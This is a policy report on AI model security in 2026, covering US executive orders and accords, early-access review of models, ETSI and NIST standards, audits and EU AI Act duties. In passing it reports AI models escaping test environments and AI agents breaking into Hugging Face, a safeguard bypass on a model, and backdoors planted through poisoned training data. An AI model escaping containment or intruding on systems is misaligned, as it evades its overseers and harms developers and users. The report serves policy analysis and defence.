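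| Physical and digital security of data centres | Technicians who can reach memory slots |
| Technical support like that for defence contractors | Developers with little experience of state attackers |

The list fits the problem, but agencies "may" offer these things, so a company cannot count on any of them.

Sharing information could help particularly with distillation. If a rival questions several companies' models, each company sees only part of the pattern. In April 2026, the White House science office described "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models and told agencies to share information about them with companies, according to ARI's *The Invisible Backbone*. (ARI, or Americans for Responsible Innovation, is a Washington nonprofit that wants stronger federal rules for AI.)

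Under voluntary agreements, AI companies mostly give the government access to their models. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers joined in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Companies can also share details of attacks and of flaws their models find in other people's software.

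A company that declines one of the memorandum's security partnerships loses only the help it would have received. Government contractors face a greater risk, because the memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Those policies include keeping AI systems confidential and intact, so an agency could use them to drop a supplier with careless security, but they also cover ideological bias and other matters unrelated to security. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, expects agencies to write the policies into contracts.

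One of these policies requires that no supplier be able to disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers if a supplier changes its mind or an intruder gets into its network. But it could also slow an urgent repair, because a supplier that discovers a backdoor would have to wait for approval before replacing the model. The contract should therefore name someone who can approve changes at any hour.

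### What the documents promise and by when

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), part of a database of AI policies, reproduces the administration's main AI plan, which dates from July 2025. The table lists the plan's promises alongside those of the later documents.

| Document | Operative words | Who acts | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | "Collaborate with" developers to protect their AI | Pentagon, Homeland Security, CAISI | None | Nothing to measure against |
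| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | "Establish" a centre for sharing information on AI threats | Homeland Security | None | ARI still saw a gap in August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026 | "Form" a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | 2 July | Launched in mid-July |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026 | "Design a voluntary framework" for early access to models | Treasury, NSA, CISA | 1 August | Agreed on 4 August, not published |
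| NSPM-11, 5 June 2026 | "Develop partnerships" with "willing" companies | Pentagon, Energy, national intelligence, NSA | 3 October | Agencies need not announce any |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | "Implement" internal controls and work with an auditor | Six AI companies | None at first, then 31 December and 31 January | Not yet due |

An agency that says it will "collaborate" with AI developers commits to very little, because a single meeting would count. Saying it will "establish" an information-sharing centre is a firmer commitment. Such a centre collects reports of attacks from its members, removes details that would identify the victim, and warns the other members. If a company reported malicious code in a labelling tool, for example, a hospital using the same tool could hear about it that day.

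In its paper, published 13 months after the plan, ARI still described AI as lacking mechanisms for sharing information. The centre therefore either did not exist by then or had not done much.

The plan is stricter about the government's own computers. Data centres that run AI for the military and intelligence agencies "must be resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is roughly RAND's SL5. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and NIST are to write standards for these data centres with industry. Commercial data centres could adopt the same standards, but the plan doesn't require them to, even for a company whose models the government considers a national asset.

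### What the June order protects

President Trump's order of 2 June followed the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws. The order's stated policy includes preventing theft, but none of the nine actions in the Federal Register text directs an agency to help AI companies prevent it.

Four of the nine strengthen the government's own defences. National security bodies, the Pentagon and CISA must each prioritise protecting federal systems, and the personnel office must widen a hiring scheme. In early June CISA was already preparing a binding directive on attacks that use AI, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

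Two more actions, the search for grant money and the clearinghouse, concern software flaws. The clearinghouse is meant to stop different groups from duplicating or disrupting each other's work. If three companies' models found the same flaw in a popular container tool in the same week, the clearinghouse would confirm that the flaw is real, merge the reports, rank the flaw against others and coordinate the distribution of a patch. AI companies would benefit because they use such tools. A flaw in Nvidia's container toolkit, for example, could have exposed every customer on a shared machine. But a collection of confirmed, unpatched flaws would also be valuable to spies, and the order contains no specific instructions for protecting it.

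The attorney general must also give priority to cases against people who use AI to break into computers. This would cover a thief who used AI agents to break in and steal a developer's model weights. It would not cover an engineer who copied the weights onto a drive, though ordinary criminal law would still apply.

The remaining two actions create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a framework for giving the government early access to models that exceed a threshold. The order does address model theft here, because officials must protect whatever companies hand over.

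### Unreleased models in government hands

Under the order, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Public release could come much later. An earlier version allowed 90 days. *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (Insurance Journal, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a Trump ally who had advised the White House on AI, as calling the change "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

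The companies agreed to the framework at a White House meeting on 4 August. The administration did not publish it, so its contents are known only from leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) collected these two days after the meeting. According to the leaks, several administration officials will run the reviews, rather than a single agency. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, which will be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them.

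High security and logging are sensible requirements because the review gives attackers another target. The added risk depends on what "access" means, which the order does not define. It could mean that the government receives a copy of the weights, or that its staff query a model on the developer's machines.

A government copy is far riskier because a thief could attack whichever site was weaker, and the launch-ready version is the one most worth stealing. The 30-day limit gives only limited protection. At 1 megabyte per second, a thief who got in on the first day could take a 1-terabyte model by the thirteenth, well before the government deleted its copy on day 30.

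If government staff only send questions to a model, its weights stay with the developer. A stolen government password would let an intruder use the model, but the developer could shut off the account. However, the developer could see the government's classified test questions, and officials could not inspect the weights for backdoors. A jointly supervised machine at the developer's site, disconnected from the internet, might satisfy both sides, but it would need strict rules on who may enter and what may be taken out.

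Nolan cites Axios as reporting that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, and takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the review would reduce insider risk for a month and restrict companies' private use of unreleased models. But "employees" could also mean government employees, and only the unpublished text would settle it.

Giving trusted partners access to a model creates more credentials to protect, even if it does not create more copies of the weights. In June, Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the scheme that gives approved users access to Mythos. The framework gives officials a say in choosing such partners, and the government has security reasons both to add partners and to limit their number. More partners can fix more software before criminals find the flaws, but each new account adds a password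 that thieves could steal and another route for distillation.

Nolan's sources say the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but that neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined. The framework could instead cover models trained with computing power above a published threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that such a threshold is useful only as a first screen, because developers can structure training to stay under it or improve a model cheaply afterwards. The NSA's classified test avoids that problem, but companies cannot check its results against a public rule.

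The framework excludes models with downloadable weights, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). This makes sense for preventing theft, since anyone can already download the weights. However, the exclusion leaves tampering with those files unaddressed and omits Chinese open models, which worry officials for other reasons.

### What the Accord's auditors must examine

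On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud providers, did not sign. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

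The Accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies accepted for these at a meeting on 3 December. Each company must form the team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. The weakest commitment is on the board committee, which companies "will aim" to convene by 31 January, in the White House wording reported by CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

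The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes commitments by companies to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to make sure that models do not hack other systems. An auditor assesses whether those controls work. "Cybersecurity" here means a model's ability to attack computers. The quoted commitments do not mention weights, training data or staff access, and auditors do not have to examine whether a company can prevent theft. A company could therefore get a clean report even if a hundred employees could copy its best model.

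The audit may still catch some security failures by accident. An auditor who checks whether a model can escape from a test environment has to examine its network connections, its credentials and the isolation of the machine, and the same barriers slow down a thief. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models had left such an environment, so a good containment audit would have examined the relevant barriers. It would not have to cover the offices, suppliers or laptops through which research secrets leak.

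Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) compares the Accord to the voluntary promises President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023, which included investing in cybersecurity and protection against insiders to prevent theft of unreleased model weights. The six companies could restore that promise in their minimum standards. Crowell & Moring warns that joint standards may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs are already suing over alleged coordination to slow AI development, but a shared rule about securing weights would be easier to defend than one about the pace of research.

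The companies also need to choose auditors carefully. The government will not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Bill Wright of the data storage company Everpure, quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, says auditors need records of what data trained a model, how the model changed and what it did in use. He warns that attackers who alter these records can destroy the audit trail, and recommends locked copies, which his company has an interest in selling. The advice is sound, but an auditor holding all those records becomes a target for theft, as the supplier Mercor was, especially if several of the six companies hire the same firm.

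### Whether AI should be a critical infrastructure sector

ARI wants the president to make AI the country's seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. American law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. Under four tests CISA has proposed, a new sector should be coherent, its disruption should do severe damage, existing rules should leave a gap, and the coordination that comes with the status should help.

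The sector ARI proposes would include model developers, data centres built for AI, makers of specialised chips, and the platforms that deliver models to customers. ARI argues that a flaw in one leading model can spread to everything built on it, and that Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres show that AI computing is already a target.

Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would bring a lead agency, intelligence assessments for the industry, a place in the national plan for managing risks, and priority for the companies whose failure would do the most harm. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, adds that federal services for such sectors, including incident response, security software and tailored threat warnings, are often free. ARI also wants companies to be subject to a 2022 law that requires reporting of cyber incidents.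 It asks Congress to have CISA audit data centres and develop enforceable standards, which would go well beyond partnership.

The government has turned down similar requests. In 2024 the Biden administration refused separate status for space systems because it considered them already part of many sectors, and for the bioeconomy because it did not consider the risks distinctive enough. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that the same case had been made for space and cloud computing as for AI. He expects frontier models to be covered one day, but perhaps within the existing information technology and telecommunications sectors.

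ARI replies that no agency has authority over AI's risks comparable to that of the agencies overseeing space, and that poisoning, distillation and the theft of weights have no parallel elsewhere. The second claim is only partly right. Poisoning and distillation are distinctive, but the intruders in this year's cases mostly used stolen credentials and tampered packages, which threaten any sector. The overlap objection is therefore strong for data centres and weaker for training data and models.

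ARI's definition also leaves out some relevant software suppliers, because it covers organisations whose primary purpose is developing or running AI systems. It would include Hugging Face but not Aqua, whose security scanner was the starting point for the attack on LiteLLM. Free incident response would be worth more to a small software supplier than to OpenAI, so the government should choose whom to help based on which tools AI companies depend on.

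Hayden also predicts a fight between agencies over who leads. ARI's Jessica Maksimov prefers CISA, which already manages eight sectors and works across departments. But the administration has divided the work among several agencies. The Treasury runs the clearinghouse, the NSA director decides which models count as frontier models, and the director of national intelligence leads the task force that oversees the Accord. A developer whose weights are stolen might not know which of them to contact first. A designation would formally settle that, but the agencies that now do the work could keep most of the expertise and influence.

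The most valuable part of ARI's proposal is probably the reporting duty. A lead agency with reports from other victims of the Trivy attack could have warned LiteLLM's makers directly in the days before attackers reached them. The government could impose such a duty without deciding whether AI is its own sector.

### How voluntary the agreements are

Just Security, a law and policy publication, notes that the June order uses the word "voluntary" twice, for the clearinghouse and for the early-access framework. It argues that courts would block compulsory licensing that Congress had not authorized. The order also disclaims any licensing requirement. Formally, a developer can refuse to take part and release its model when it likes.

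Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used existing export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 model and the more restricted Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and officials feared that people would use the model for cyberattacks. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone for nineteen days.

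A White House official described the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic said that other available models could do the same things. To get the controls lifted, it agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request but without an order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that this case and another prove the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank is critical of Trump, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute has also called the system de facto licensing. The White House rejects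 the description, and an official told CNBC that it does not approve companies' releases. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reported the official's statement, also reported that the administration had begun deciding who could use the newest models.

The critics have the stronger argument about the handful of companies with leading closed models, each of which has now seen the government withdraw a rival's main product in an evening. The evidence is limited, though, because Commerce acted before the framework existed, so Anthropic was not being punished for declining a review, and no company is known to have refused one since. Commerce also did not strictly break the June order. The order's disclaimer says only that the section on frontier models does not authorise licensing, and it does not stop an agency from using other powers.

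Secrecy makes the pressure on companies harder to judge. Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in October. A company that does not know the criteria has reason to agree to any request, in case refusing harms it. Publishing the rules for coverage, access and appeals would remove much of this uncertainty without revealing the classified tests.

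The government has used this pressure mainly to influence who may use a model, and much less to make companies protect it. The closest thing to a security condition is Anthropic's promise to look for risks and report malicious activity, and Commerce negotiated its terms in private. A developer can still turn down help with staff vetting or data-centre security without any known penalty. The agreements that could do most to prevent theft are therefore voluntary in practice. This spares companies from intrusive demands, but it also lets the developers who most need help refuse it, and the public will not find out until after a theft.

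## Codes of practice, technical standards and audits

The six companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to hire auditors, but the government has not prescribed what those auditors should test. A technical standard can specify this by turning a broad aim, such as protecting AI, into requirements with fixed wording. An organisation meets each requirement through controls (specific measures such as an access limit or a log), and an auditor looks for evidence that the controls exist and work.

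### One requirement, from Britain to Europe

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a voluntary code on AI security on 31 January 2025. In *Government responds to call for views*, the trade association techUK linked the code to the government's plan for wider use of AI, reasoning that businesses and public services will adopt AI more readily if they trust its security.

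DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) contains 13 principles for three main groups: developers, who create or adapt models; system operators, who run them; and data custodians, who control the data. It excludes academics whose systems are never used outside the laboratory, and probably also organisations that sell or offer models without developing or deploying them. That could exempt a site that only hosts other people's models, even if thousands of users download from it.

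The Code requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. It recommends that the record include at least the web address of each page and the date and time of collection. DSIT reasons that developers will usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all. Like an AI bill of materials, the record lets a developer check whether its model trained on a source that later turns out to be bad.

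DSIT submitted the Code to ETSI, one of three bodies the EU recognises to write European standards. ETSI turned it into a technical specification in April 2025 and then into a European Standard, EN 304 223, adopted on 8 December 2025. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets a deadline of 30 September 2026 for national standards bodies to adopt the text and withdraw conflicting standards. European Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

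The wording of the requirement on public data stayed the same through all these stages. The British government promised to update the Code to match ETSI's version, but DSIT's web page introducing it, *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025), listed no update as of May 2026.

### The evidence an assessor would ask for

ETSI's standard has 72 provisions, and 49 of them contain at least one "shall". ETSI leaves the methods for checking the provisions to a separate document, TS 104 216, which was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The table gives the kind of evidence a careful assessor might request from the company with the bird app.

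| What the standard asks for | Strength | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An inventory of assets and how they connect | Shall | The inventory, and a server the assessor picks at random to see whether it is listed |
| Tools to track and authenticate assets and control versions | Shall | The recorded hash of the model in use, which the assessor recomputes |
| Protection of training and test data against unauthorised access | Shall | The list of accounts that can read the photographs, and a failed attempt to open them from another account |
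| A record of how the company obtained public data, and from where | Shall | The collection log |
| A web address and time for each item | Should | Fifty photographs chosen by the assessor and traced back to the log |
| The ability to restore a known good state | Should | A timed recovery from backup |

One word makes the fourth row a requirement and the fifth only a recommendation. A company that records only "Common Crawl, 2025" has arguably met the requirement, but that entry is too broad to trace a poisoned page. A buyer who cares about poisoning should therefore make the fifth row a duty in the contract.

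Some requirements leave the assessor to judge how much is enough. Developers must put "proportionate protections" in place where training data or weights could be confidential, but the provision sets no fixed minimum. A company could therefore argue that a password is proportionate for weights that cost $100 million to train. RAND's security levels are more useful here because they tie each set of measures to a type of attacker.

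ETSI also seems to have made a small editing mistake. The standard refers readers to its supply chain clause for details on securing training data, but the relevant rules are in the preceding clause, on infrastructure. That clause requires developers to create separate environments for development and tuning, give people and programs only the access they need, and keep non-public training data inside those environments.

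EN 304 223 covers training as well as deployed systems, but only in general terms. In June 2026, ETSI (2026) added a specification for the computing platforms on which developers train and run models. It sets out security functions for the platform and covers the protection of models and data in storage, in transit and in use.

### NIST's profile and control overlays

NIST is working on two documents that cover similar ground. One, the Cyber AI Profile, adds advice about AI to the Cybersecurity Framework, a list of security outcomes that many organisations already use, and proposes a priority for each outcome from 1 (highest) to 3. For securing AI, Megas and colleagues give priority 1 to keeping inventories of data and metadata, the outcome closest to ETSI's data requirement. They give priority 3 to keeping an inventory of hardware, because ordinary practice is enough.

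NIST's draft asks organisations to track the source of their data and, unlike ETSI's standard, the changes that programs make to the data in memory during training, such as cropping or flipping photographs. An attacker who altered the cropping code could spoil the training without changing a stored file, and a log of web addresses would not reveal it.

The profile suits a manager deciding what to do first, but an assessor needs more detail. That is the job of the control overlays. NIST has a large catalogue of numbered security controls, SP 800-53, and an overlay selects the ones that matter for a particular use and explains how to apply them. NIST (2026) describes three steps in an outline of the first overlay:

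1. Match each type of attack in NIST's list of attacks on AI to the controls that would counter it.
2. Set apart the controls that an organisation should already have in place.
3. Adapt the selected controls to the use in question.

The outline's candidate controls for poisoning include ones on provenance, file integrity and accepting inputs only from trusted sources in approved formats. The approved-formats control would have been useful at Hugging Face, where the intruder got in through dataset files that pointed to other files. Under another control, least privilege, organisations work out the minimum access rights for users, services, models and pipelines. An assessor can check this by listing what each pipeline's credential allows and asking why the pipeline needs each permission.

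NIST's outline assumes a "moderate impact" system, where a breach would do serious but not catastrophic damage. That level fits its two examples, a model that predicts when machines will fail and one that screens job applicants, but it is too low for a leading developer's newest model weights. NIST plans a separate overlay for AI developers and says it will reconsider the assumption.

Progress has been slow. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the 2026 financial year, which began in October 2025, and later moved the target to the quarter ending in June 2026. By 20 October, the project's page, now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed nothing more recent than the January outline. The profile has not advanced much further. NIST held three working sessions on it in April and May 2026, but the *Cyber SI Profile* page still gave its status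 as "Reviewing Comments" in November.

A third NIST document, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), covers the data centres where developers train models. It responds to the AI Action Plan's call for standards for high-security data centres, starting from NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers and examining what AI changes. The document divides a data centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management. The access zone has to do more than in a supercomputer because an AI data centre offers more services to the outside world.

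Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment and leave the site, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a related project. That project is therefore mostly responsible for the threat from technicians who can reach a server's memory slots, as in the TEE.fail attack. The draft is an analysis and not yet a set of requirements.

### Singapore's guidelines, and how the documents compare

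Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published voluntary guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024, three months before the British Code. They are mainly for system owners and cover an AI system from planning to disposal. During development, they advise owners to identify, track and protect AI-related assets and to secure the development environment. A companion guide collects practical measures from industry and researchers. Owners can choose among these measures, which makes the guidelines easy for a small company to use but a weak basis for a certificate.

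| Document | Status in late 2026 | Intended users | Covers training infrastructure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Code | In force since January 2025, voluntary | Developers, operators, data custodians | Yes, in general terms |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Adopted; national deadline passed in September 2026 | The same groups | Yes, in general terms |
| ETSI's platform specification | Published June 2026 | Designers of AI computing platforms | Yes, its main subject |
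| NIST's profile | Preliminary draft | Any organisation that uses or builds AI, or defends against AI-enabled attacks | Partly, through data and supply chains |
| NIST's overlays | Outline of the first; series due in 2027 | Organisations with a security programme; developers in a later volume | Fine-tuning first, developers' systems later |
| NIST's data-centre analysis | Draft; comments closed in September 2026 | Data-centre operators, their customers and model owners | Yes, except the site, staff and supply chain |
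| Singapore's guidelines | Published October 2024, voluntary | System owners | The development environment, in general terms |

EN 304 223 is the only realistic choice in the table for an organisation that wants to be assessed now. The NIST overlays will probably be easier to audit once they exist, because each control has a number, a defined scope and a place in a catalogue that American auditors already know.

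Contracts can make voluntary documents nearly compulsory. Britain's AI Standards Hub suggests that buyers can cite EN 304 223 in their requirements for suppliers. In the United States, federal purchasing rules already require contractors to implement SP 800-53, and the law firm Wiley expects the data-centre guidance to follow the same path, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. Crowell & Moring thinks that regulators, and plaintiffs who argue that a company was careless, could use even the draft profile as a benchmark (Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*).

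### Work on the highest security level

Unlike RAND's SL5, none of these documents is meant to stop the strongest states from stealing a model. The SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, is trying to make SL5 achievable. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of the group's two leaders, said the aim was to let American AI companies adopt SL5 within three years if they choose to, which means by about mid-2028. She estimated informally that most leading developers were then finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, and that a few might have parts of SL4.

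Thiergart argued that the usual methods for protecting state secrets would not work well at AI companies. Many of their technical staff are not American citizens, and government clearances take too long. Strictly compartmentalising information would slow research too much, few engineers would move to the desert to live beside a data centre, and there is no time to move the whole supply chain to the United States. An SL5 standard would therefore have to specify compensating controls, which are measures that make up for missing ones. For example, a company that cannot vet an engineer to government standards might have to ensure that no single engineer can access the model weights.

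She also wanted much simpler systems, since every extra component gives attackers another way in, and she wanted companies to treat AI models as possible insider threats. It was still an open question whether a company could serve customers from an SL5 system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, which compares existing standards with the needs of AI data centres, avoids this question by considering only centres that have one owner and one tenant and only train frontier models. A first SL5 standard should probably have the same scope. Training needs far less contact with the outside world, so a company could isolate it first and leave customer services at a lower security level.

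### What an audit can show, and who can do one

An audit can establish that a control existed and worked on the day of the test, in the systems the auditor examined. NIST's guide to assessing SP 800-53 controls uses three methods: examining records, interviewing staff and testing the control. Testing is the most convincing. A policy may require separate accounts for the programs that clean and publish data, and staff may believe the accounts are separate, but only a test will reveal that both programs use the same key.

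Auditors usually check a sample, which can easily miss a rare fault. If a company has 200 accounts and a set-up error has given one of them full administrator rights, as happened at Hugging Face, an auditor who checks 20 accounts at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding the error. A short program that lists the rights of all 200 accounts would find it, so auditors should sample only what a program can't check.

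Sampling is close to useless for detecting poisoned data. If a training set of 10 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, an auditor who reads 1,000 documents at random has about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing even one of them, and may not recognise it. The auditor can confirm that the company logs its sources and restricts who may change the data, but this does not show that the data is clean.

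Audits also go out of date. ETSI (2026) considers point-in-time audits "no longer sufficient" for AI systems, which change with every update and retraining, and has published a method for automated, continuous assessment. Automated assessment works well for facts a program can read, such as access rights or whether a model's hash matches its record, but less well for judgements, such as whether a protection is proportionate. The assessment program also becomes a target for attackers, as the scanner Trivy did.

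National accreditation bodies check the firms that issue certificates under ISO 27001, the main international standard for security management. An AI audit also requires someone who understands how a model learns from its data, because a conventional tester can find an open port but may not notice that anyone can edit the data's labels. ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant AI skills but does not require them, so a company could test itself and still claim to follow EN 304 223. Buyers should therefore ask who did the testing and who paid for it.

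Few private firms could test SL5 realistically, because it is meant to stop attacks by intelligence agencies. Thiergart suggested that America's intelligence agencies carry out trial attacks on these defences. They are probably the only American organisations with the skills, but the results would be secret, so the public would have to accept a pass without seeing the evidence.

### Whether certification reduces breaches

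Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies five basic controls, including prompt software updates and limits on user access. The government reports that organisations with these controls make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims over cyber incidents. The controls stop common attacks, so they surely account for some of the difference. But organisations that seek certification are probably more careful to begin with, and a comparison of claims cannot separate the effect of certification from that of existing care.

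The figure also reflects common attacks on ordinary companies, mostly by criminals looking for easy targets. It is no reason to expect a similar drop in attacks by states, which can spend months looking for a weakness that a certificate does not cover. EN 304 223 is too new for a comparable figure, but insurers could produce one within a few years if they asked AI companies whether they follow the standard and compared claims among companies of similar size and type.

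### The objection that checklists lag behind attacks

DSIT opened its consultation on the Code in May 2024, and the deadline for national adoption of the European standard based on it came more than 28 months later. In between, Souly and colleagues showed that 250 documents could plant a backdoor, TeamPCP used a security scanner to carry out attacks, and AI agents broke into Hugging Face. No provision in the standard deals with AI agents by name.

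NIST has the same difficulty. It is building its overlays on the 2025 edition of its list of attacks. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that focuses on attacks on agents. When the profile came out, Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni told SiliconANGLE (2025) that it lacked guidance for systems in which one AI directs another. Critics add that a company that passes an audit may stop looking for anything the audit did not cover.

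The reply is that most attacks, including this year's, exploit weaknesses with well-known remedies. General wording also stays relevant for longer. One ETSI provision, which limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs, applies equally well to agents, though it doesn't mention them. The log of data sources likewise remains useful when attackers invent new poisoning methods.

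General wording is harder to check, though. EN 304 223 tells developers to follow "secure software supply chain processes" without naming any. LiteLLM's developers ran a security scan on every build, and an assessor might have accepted that as evidence, but the attackers got in through the scanner, whose version was not pinned. It is sensible to keep the principles stable and put details such as pinned versions and cooldowns in a companion guide that experts revise several times a year. ETSI already has companion guides, but their usefulness depends on how often it updates them.

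## Legal duties on AI developers and cloud operators

An organisation can ignore a voluntary standard unless a customer requires it, but it must follow any law that applies to it. Each law covers only the companies, systems and events it defines. As of December 2026, the EU, China and California all have binding rules on AI security, but their definitions differ so much that the theft of the same model could require a report within hours in one place and no report in another.

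### Security duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate security rules for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk systems are those the Act lists because their mistakes could do serious harm, such as software that screens job applicants or AI in a medical device. Under Article 15, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must protect it from outsiders who try to change its behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, tampering with ready-made models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

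The article gives no figures, so a provider of recruitment software, for example, has to decide which attacks are likely, choose its defences and document both. In most cases it then assesses its own compliance, and national authorities can inspect later.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for recruitment software and most other listed uses, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for these uses is 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. For AI built into products, it is 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards before the duties began. A hospital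 that buys an AI system in 2027 to read X-rays therefore cannot rely on Article 15 and should write protection against poisoning into the contract.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, took effect on schedule in August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. Article 55 requires providers of such models to give the model and its physical infrastructure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, so a provider that rents its chips needs to know who can open the servers.

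The best guide to what "adequate" means is the code of practice that independent experts wrote for the European Commission in 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined that year. Signatories commit to naming the attackers their security should stop, which must include at least outside criminals and insiders, roughly OC3 on RAND's scale. They have to add states only if they expect states to attack them, and any leading developer should expect this.

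The code describes protections for unreleased weights, including a register of every device that holds them, encryption, background checks on staff with access, and independent security reviews. A company may substitute measures that work equally well. It doesn't have to protect a model this way if anyone can already download a more capable one.

### What a harmonised standard changes

A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has requested from a European standards body and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. Companies may choose not to follow it, but if a company does follow it, authorities must presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to show why.

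A harmonised standard would let the recruitment company show an inspector evidence for each clause. Without one, the company has to persuade the inspector that its defences against poisoning are appropriate, and the inspector may have a different idea of what that means.

Following ETSI's EN 304 223 shows care but creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission asked the other two recognised standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the Act's standards. Providers of general-purpose models may rely on the code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but the Commission can still find that they did not comply.

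The presumption makes it more important to keep standards current. If attackers develop a new method in 2029, a company that follows a 2027 standard is still presumed to comply with the law. The Commission can remove a standard from the Official Journal, but it would first have to notice the problem and go through a formal procedure.

### The AI Office's first questions

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as a sequence that begins with requests for information.

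The AI Office sent its first requests in late August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets. In the first, the office asked developers of advanced models how they protect the models against physical, human and AI-related risks, how outside experts test them, and how the developers monitor them after release. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. These requests mainly concerned copyright, but public summaries could also help outsiders identify which models used a source later found to be poisoned.

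Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office had been "very cooperative" until it sent the requests. He thinks the requests show that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

In early November the Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from test environments, as in the Hugging Face intrusion. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said formal investigations were possible later.

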